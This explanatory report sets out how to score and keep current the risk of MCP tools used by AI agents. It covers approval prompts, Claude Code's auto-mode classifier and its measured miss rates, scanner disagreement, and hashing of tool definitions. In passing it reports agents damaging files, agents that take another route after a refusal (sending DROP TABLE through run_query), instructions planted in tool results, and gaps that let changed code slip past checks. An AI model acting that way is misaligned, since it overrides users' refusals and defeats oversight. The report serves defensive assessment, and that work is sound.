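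Many prompts also give people too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval, which some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts, contributed to 80 of these, and prompts that didn't show what a command would do contributed to 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

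One remedy is to show the effect of a call. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) describes a system that first runs a command in a sandbox and reports what changed. In one case, a user asked for a database migration that also dropped three tables. Claude Code's automatic check allowed the command because the user had requested exactly that. The sandbox report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough to justify blocking the command. A prompt for `delete_table` could give the number of records and the time of the last backup. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends showing whether an action is recoverable and reserving stronger warnings for those that aren't.

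Another way to reduce approval prompts is to make harmless calls safe enough to run without them. Anthropic reports that a sandbox limiting Claude Code's access to files and network addresses reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Similarly, once the customer-database server's `run_query` has a read-only account, the company can stop asking employees to approve queries and save their attention for deletions.

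### Letting a model judge each call

A per-call classifier is a language model that allows or blocks each call in place of a person. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's version, auto mode, first lets through read-only tools and edits inside the project. The classifier checks the remaining calls against the user's messages and a list of forbidden actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A quick check flags suspicious calls, and a slower one reconsiders them. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

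Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested auto mode independently, and their results, as summarised in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, are far worse than Anthropic's:

| Test | Dangerous calls allowed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 10,000 real calls by its employees | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 52 real calls that exceeded the user's request | 17% | not measured |
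| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Anthropic: the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 calls in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of calls. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it was not. Some calls also never reached the classifier, but it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised calls that did. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents only about nine missed calls out of 52.

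Anthropic's classifier also had trouble with ambiguity. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The same error could occur in the earlier example, where an employee asks the agent to clear out the test customers.

Even so, the classifier did much better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is evidence against adding an inattentive person to a good classifier, but it is weak evidence about how an administrator who sees one well-explained request a week would do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include deleting a customer table.

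An assessor can't assume that a familiar host application still asks a person before a destructive call. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The inventory should record the host's name, version and mode.

### Crediting approval in a score

Approval should leave the severity score unchanged, so `delete_table` scores 95 with or without a prompt. It can lower the likelihood of a loss, but only under these conditions:

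- A person makes the decision, and the model can't supply the answer.
- The call fails if nobody answers, in the host and mode that the agent uses.
- The approval step covers every tool that can do the same damage.
- The prompt shows what the call would change.

A T4 tool meets the first two conditions with any host. A T3 tool meets them only if the host relays its question, and a T2 tool needs a host that prompts. The third condition matters because agents look for another way after a refusal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes. If the administrator refuses `delete_table`, the agent may send DROP TABLE through `run_query`.

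If all four conditions hold, the company can estimate the remaining likelihood:

remaining likelihood = original likelihood × (1 − share of bad calls that people refuse)

In the earlier example of expected losses, `run_query` received 2,000 calls a month and cost the company 480 minutes. Suppose that each prompt takes five seconds, and that 20 of the calls try to change data:

| Arrangement for `run_query` | Bad calls refused | Expected loss | Time spent on prompts |
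|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 0% | 480 minutes | none |
| Approval for every call | 13.6% | 415 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Approval only for calls that change data | 59.6% | 194 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Read-only account, no approval | not applicable | about 0 | none |

Asking about every call takes more time than it saves. Asking only about changes looks much better, but the 59.6% comes from Yan's participants, who were supervising everyday tasks. The company would also need a reliable way to recognise the calls that change data. The read-only account is the best choice for anyone who doesn't need to delete tables.

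For the administrators who do, the assessor should report a severity of 95 and state next to it who approves the calls, in which host, and what happens if nobody answers. Until the company has tested how often its administrators refuse a bad call, it should assume they refuse about 13.6% of bad calls, or 5% if they see dozens of prompts in a session.

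## Checking a score and keeping it current

The company's decisions about its agents depend on scores such as 95 for `delete_table` and 30 for the editing tools. Another assessor might have chosen different scores, and a later version of the server might need new ones. Before relying on a score, the company can check whether a second assessor reaches the same result, whether the scoring method separates dangerous servers from harmless ones, and whether the score changes correctly when someone deliberately alters the server.

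### Do independent scorers agree?

To test agreement, two assessors score the same tools without seeing each other's results. The share of tools they agree on can be misleading. Most tools are harmless, so two careless assessors who call nearly everything harmless will usually agree.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

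A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose one assessor calls `delete_table` and `run_query` dangerous, while another trusts the developer's label on `run_query` and calls only `delete_table` dangerous. They agree on 19 of the 20 tools, so the observed agreement is 0.95. Chance agreement depends on how often each of them uses each label:

(2/20 × 1/20) + (18/20 × 19/20) = 0.86

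Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.64. If the first assessor had flagged only `run_query` and the second only `delete_table`, they would still agree on 18 of 20 tools, but kappa would be −0.05.

Kappa can also understate agreement when dangerous cases are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, compared a language model's judgements with those of human annotators. Kappa was 0.85 for file reading but about zero for two rare kinds of violation, although raw agreement on these was high. An assessor should therefore include plenty of dangerous tools in the test and list the tools the scorers disagreed on.

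### How consistently people score

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to score four security problems each with version 3.1. On average, the participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years. One metric, Scope, asks whether an attack affects anything beyond the vulnerable component's security boundary. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers tested it, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other. (Version 4.0 no longer has this metric.)

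Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The researchers deliberately chose cases that experts found difficult, so scores for ordinary flaws would probably be more consistent.

More years of experience with CVSS did not make participants more accurate, but those who used the official documentation while scoring did better. A company could apply this to tool scores by putting its rulings on hard cases, such as whether a sent email counts as irreversible, on the scoring form.

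People seem to agree more readily on what a tool does than on how risky it is. Yan had three people label 538 tools from 36 MCP servers. Agreement was 0.88 for the type of action and 0.89 for data sensitivity and contact with outside parties, on kappa-like measures that allow more than two raters. The labellers saw only names, descriptions and schemas, so all three could have agreed on a label that didn't match the tool's code.

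Whole servers may be harder to judge than single tools. Stein compared people's judgements with a language model's on whether a tool or server could act. Raw agreement was 81% for tools and 78% for servers, while kappa fell further, from 0.7 for tools to 0.5 for servers.

### How reliably language models score

In *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate 6,108 tools on five levels, from safe to critical, using only the tools' names and descriptions. The models' agreement on a kappa-like measure was 0.86 for a collection with standardised descriptions and 0.52 for one with vaguer descriptions. The researchers accepted unanimous ratings, used the median when ratings differed by one level, and reviewed larger disagreements themselves.

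An expert who had not seen the resulting labels then rated 150 of the tools. The expert chose the same level for 60.0% and came within one level for 77.3%. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.36. Calling every tool safe would have matched about 62% of the labels in the full collection, so 60% is a poor result. Most of the larger disagreements involved tools with vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, which the expert rated as riskier than their labels indicated.

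Models do better with a narrower question. In Yan's test, a language model matched the human consensus on the main action for 95.8% of tools, but the match was only about 86% for data sensitivity and for contact with outside parties. A company could reasonably let a model sort tools by action and have a person decide the risk level.

Models have similar trouble with CVSS. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 reports of software flaws whose CVSS ratings vendors and researchers had already agreed on. With the best prompts, a model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, while always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. Wrong ratings tended to be too high. When the prompt included one worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 Low flaws.

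These were older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Feng and colleagues cite *From Description to Score* (2025), in which GPT-5 did better, with about 79% accuracy on individual CVSS metrics, but an overall score depends on eight of them.

Their explanation for the high scores also applies to tools. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but a low score requires evidence that nothing worse can happen, which written reports and tool descriptions rarely contain. A model can easily identify a risk in `run_query`, but it can't confirm that a lookup is harmless without the code.

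A model's arithmetic also needs checking. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model's written CVSS score matched the score calculated from its own metric values in only 3.4% of cases. Recalculating the score in software makes it reproducible but not more accurate. In the same test, the recalculated scores were off by 2.08 points on average, compared with 1.58 for the written ones.

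Automatic scanners often disagree too. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 agent skills. At least one flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) also compared three skill scanners and found a kappa of at most 0.08 for any pair. The scanners look for different problems, so disagreement doesn't prove any of them wrong, but it is a good reason not to let one scanner decide which skills to allow.

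### Does the score separate servers that differ?

For this test, the company needs servers whose differences it already knows. It could make three copies of the customer-database server, one with only the lookups, one with the lookups and the editing tools, and one with all 20 tools. If a method can't put these in the right order, the company should not trust its ranking of unfamiliar servers. The program mcp-sec-audit did badly on a comparable test by Huang and colleagues, giving five servers with different problems the same score of 60.7.

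Cisco's mcp-scanner did even worse in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). Running offline with only its pattern-matching rules, it flagged 15.9% of sessions with a tampered server and 16.3% of harmless ones, so a flag gave no useful information about tampering. The scanner reads only the list of tools, so it could not detect changes made only in the code. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 malicious servers built for the test.

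The company also has to decide which differences the score should detect. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested scanners on servers with no known flaws of the type it studied and counted every warning as a false alarm. Cisco's scanner raised some of these false alarms because its language model classified tools by their descriptions instead of their code and labelled legitimately powerful ones unsafe. Such a warning is wrong in a score for flaws but correct in a score for capabilities, so the two kinds of score need separate test sets.

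A scanner that separates servers well on average may still be unreliable for particular types of finding. For *Same Name, Different Server*, one person checked 294 scanner findings by hand and found that 56% were correct. The figure was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% for command injection, so a server score that weights command injection heavily would largely reflect false alarms.

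### Do high scores predict incidents?

These tests compare scores with people's judgements or with problems that researchers already knew about. A more informative test would check whether servers with high scores later cause more harm. Researchers could score a large set of servers, follow them for a year and count incidents such as lost or stolen data. They would have to adjust for use, since a popular server with a low score could have more incidents than a dangerous one that few people install.

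None of these studies did that. *Same Name, Different Server* found that servers with silent changes between versions had almost three times the odds of a serious scanner finding, but such a finding doesn't show that an incident occurred.

The study would also have to be large. If one server in 1,000 had a serious incident each year, following 5,000 servers for a year would yield about five incidents, too few to compare risk levels. Without such a study, a company can use a score of 95 to set priorities, but it can't convert the score into a probability of losing data.

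### Does the score respond correctly to changes?

A company can run this test without any outside data. The assessor copies the server's definitions and settings, changes one thing and scores the copy:

| Change | Correct response | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 harmless lookups | the server score does not fall | the mean falls from 16.5 to 10.75 |
| Add a second tool that deletes tables | the result gets worse | the maximum stays at 95 |
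| Rename `clear_table` to `delete_rows`, with the same code | severity stays the same | Spring AI Playground's level can rise from L3 to L5 |
| Change the label on `run_query` to read-only, with the same code | severity stays the same | Spring AI Playground's level can fall from L5 to L1 |
| Move `run_query` to a read-only account | its score falls | a score based only on tool definitions does not change |

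The maximum fails the second test, but the counts of tools at each level pass it because the number of critical tools rises from two to three. Renaming a tool may make the model more likely to call it by mistake, so the assessor can change the note on likelihood without changing the severity.

Another useful test is to reword a description and score it again, especially if a language model does the scoring. Feng and colleagues describe a report of a flaw that let someone change an account's email address without a password. A model gave it 6.1 after inferring a full account takeover that the report never claimed. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the claims from the observed effect, the same model gave it 4.2. Both scores are Medium, but a company that sorted flaws by score would have ranked this one much lower after the rewrite.

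A language model may also give different scores to identical input, so the assessor should first score the unchanged server several times. If those scores range from 88 to 96, a drop from 95 to 92 after a renaming is not evidence of a problem.

### When a score expires

A correct score can become wrong soon after the assessment. *Same Name, Different Server* compared versions of 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Between versions, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address, and 40.6% made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or destination changed. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers moved their remote address to a different host. Half of the servers that changed did so within a day of their first version.

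That study could not observe changes to the tools themselves because the registry stores no tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in the servers' initial versions had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% were no longer in use.

A score can also expire while the server stays exactly the same. Each of these events should lead the company to check part of the assessment again:

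| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New server version | changed code and dependencies, and any new tools |
| Changed description, schema or label | the tool's worst call, and any hidden instructions |
| Wider credential | every tool that uses the credential |
| New host, or a new mode in the same host | approval steps, built-in tools and credentials the agent can read |
| Another server in the session | ways for private data to get out |
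| A limit removed or changed | every score that the limit had lowered |

Some changes will escape notice, so the company should also reassess its servers at regular intervals. How often is a matter of judgement, since *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, notes that neither its own data nor the earlier advice to rescan periodically provides a measured interval for live tools. The company could start by reassessing most servers every three months and those with critical tools every month, then adjust the intervals based on how often it finds changes.

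### Pinning tool definitions

Pinning means recording the approved version of something and refusing any other. For tool definitions, a company can do this with a hash, a short string calculated from a text that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the text. The host or a gateway would work as follows:

1. When the company approves a server, the program collects each tool's name, description, schema and labels, and writes them in a fixed order so that harmless reordering has no effect.
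2. It calculates a hash for each tool and stores the hashes with the assessment.
3. It repeats the calculation whenever it receives a list of tools.
4. If a hash has changed or a new tool has appeared, it blocks that tool until somebody reviews it.

This catches a description that gains hidden instructions after approval, an argument that starts to accept free text, and a label that changes to read-only. A company can't assume its host does any of this. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, clients at the time did not alert users when a tool's definition changed.

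The hash covers only the definition, so new code behind the same definition doesn't trigger an alarm. If the operator of the customer-database server moved `run_query` from a read-only account back to one that can delete tables, the name, description and schema would stay the same, so the hash would still match even though the correct score had risen from 5 to 95.

Other checks can cover some of these gaps:

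| Change | Hash of the tool definition | Hash of the installed package | Repeated test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New description or schema | detects it | detects it if the text is in the package | may miss it |
| New code in a local server | misses it | detects it | detect it only if a test triggers the new behaviour |
| New code in a remote service | misses it | not available | detect it only if a test triggers the new behaviour |
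| Wider database account | misses it | misses it | detect it if a test attempts a deletion |

A package hash covers only the files in the package, so the company also has to pin the versions of any other packages the server installs. For remote services, *Same Name, Different Server* recommends pinning the host address. This detects a move to another host, but not new code at the same address.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes that publishers sign their tool definitions and include a hash of the formal description of the service behind each tool. Changing that description would change the hash and require the user to approve the tool again. A publisher could still add a backdoor that fits the old description. The signature confirms who issued the definition, but a dishonest publisher can sign one too.

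A company can check a tool's behaviour directly by repeating test calls. *ProbeID* (2026) describes such a test of 59 tools from 16 real servers. After 24 hours, four tools gave results that differed by more than their normal variation, although no server had changed its version number. Three of the four belonged to a weather server, whose answers are supposed to change, so a company would need to review such differences before blocking anything. For `run_query`, the company can repeat its earlier DROP TABLE test on a copy of the database with the same account rights.

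### The assessment record

To know which changes matter, the company needs a record of what each score depends on. For the limited configuration of the customer-database server, it could look like this, with an invented version number and date:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Server and version | customer-database server 2.3, with hashes of the package and tool definitions |
| Tool list | 20 tools, of which 19 are enabled and `delete_table` is off |
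| Credentials | a read-only account for `run_query` and the lookups; an account that can add and change records for the two editing tools |
| Host and session | the company's assistant, with its version and mode; no other servers or built-in tools |
| Worst call per tool | lookups: return customer or order records; `run_query`: read any table the account can access; editing tools: overwrite one record, with the old version saved |
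| Limits credited | the rights of both database accounts, and the setting that disables `delete_table` |
| Scores | 95 before limits and 30 after them; disclosure not scored |
| Evidence | code review of version 2.3; the database refused a DROP TABLE statement on a test copy |
| Date and assessor | 5 October 2026, with the assessor's name |

If an administrator gives `run_query` its old account back, the credentials field shows which tools to score again. The company can immediately restore the score of 95 for `run_query` and leave the editing tools at 30, because their account has not changed. If someone adds an email server, the deletion scores still apply, but the session field no longer matches, and the company has to assess the risk of disclosure before the agent uses both servers.
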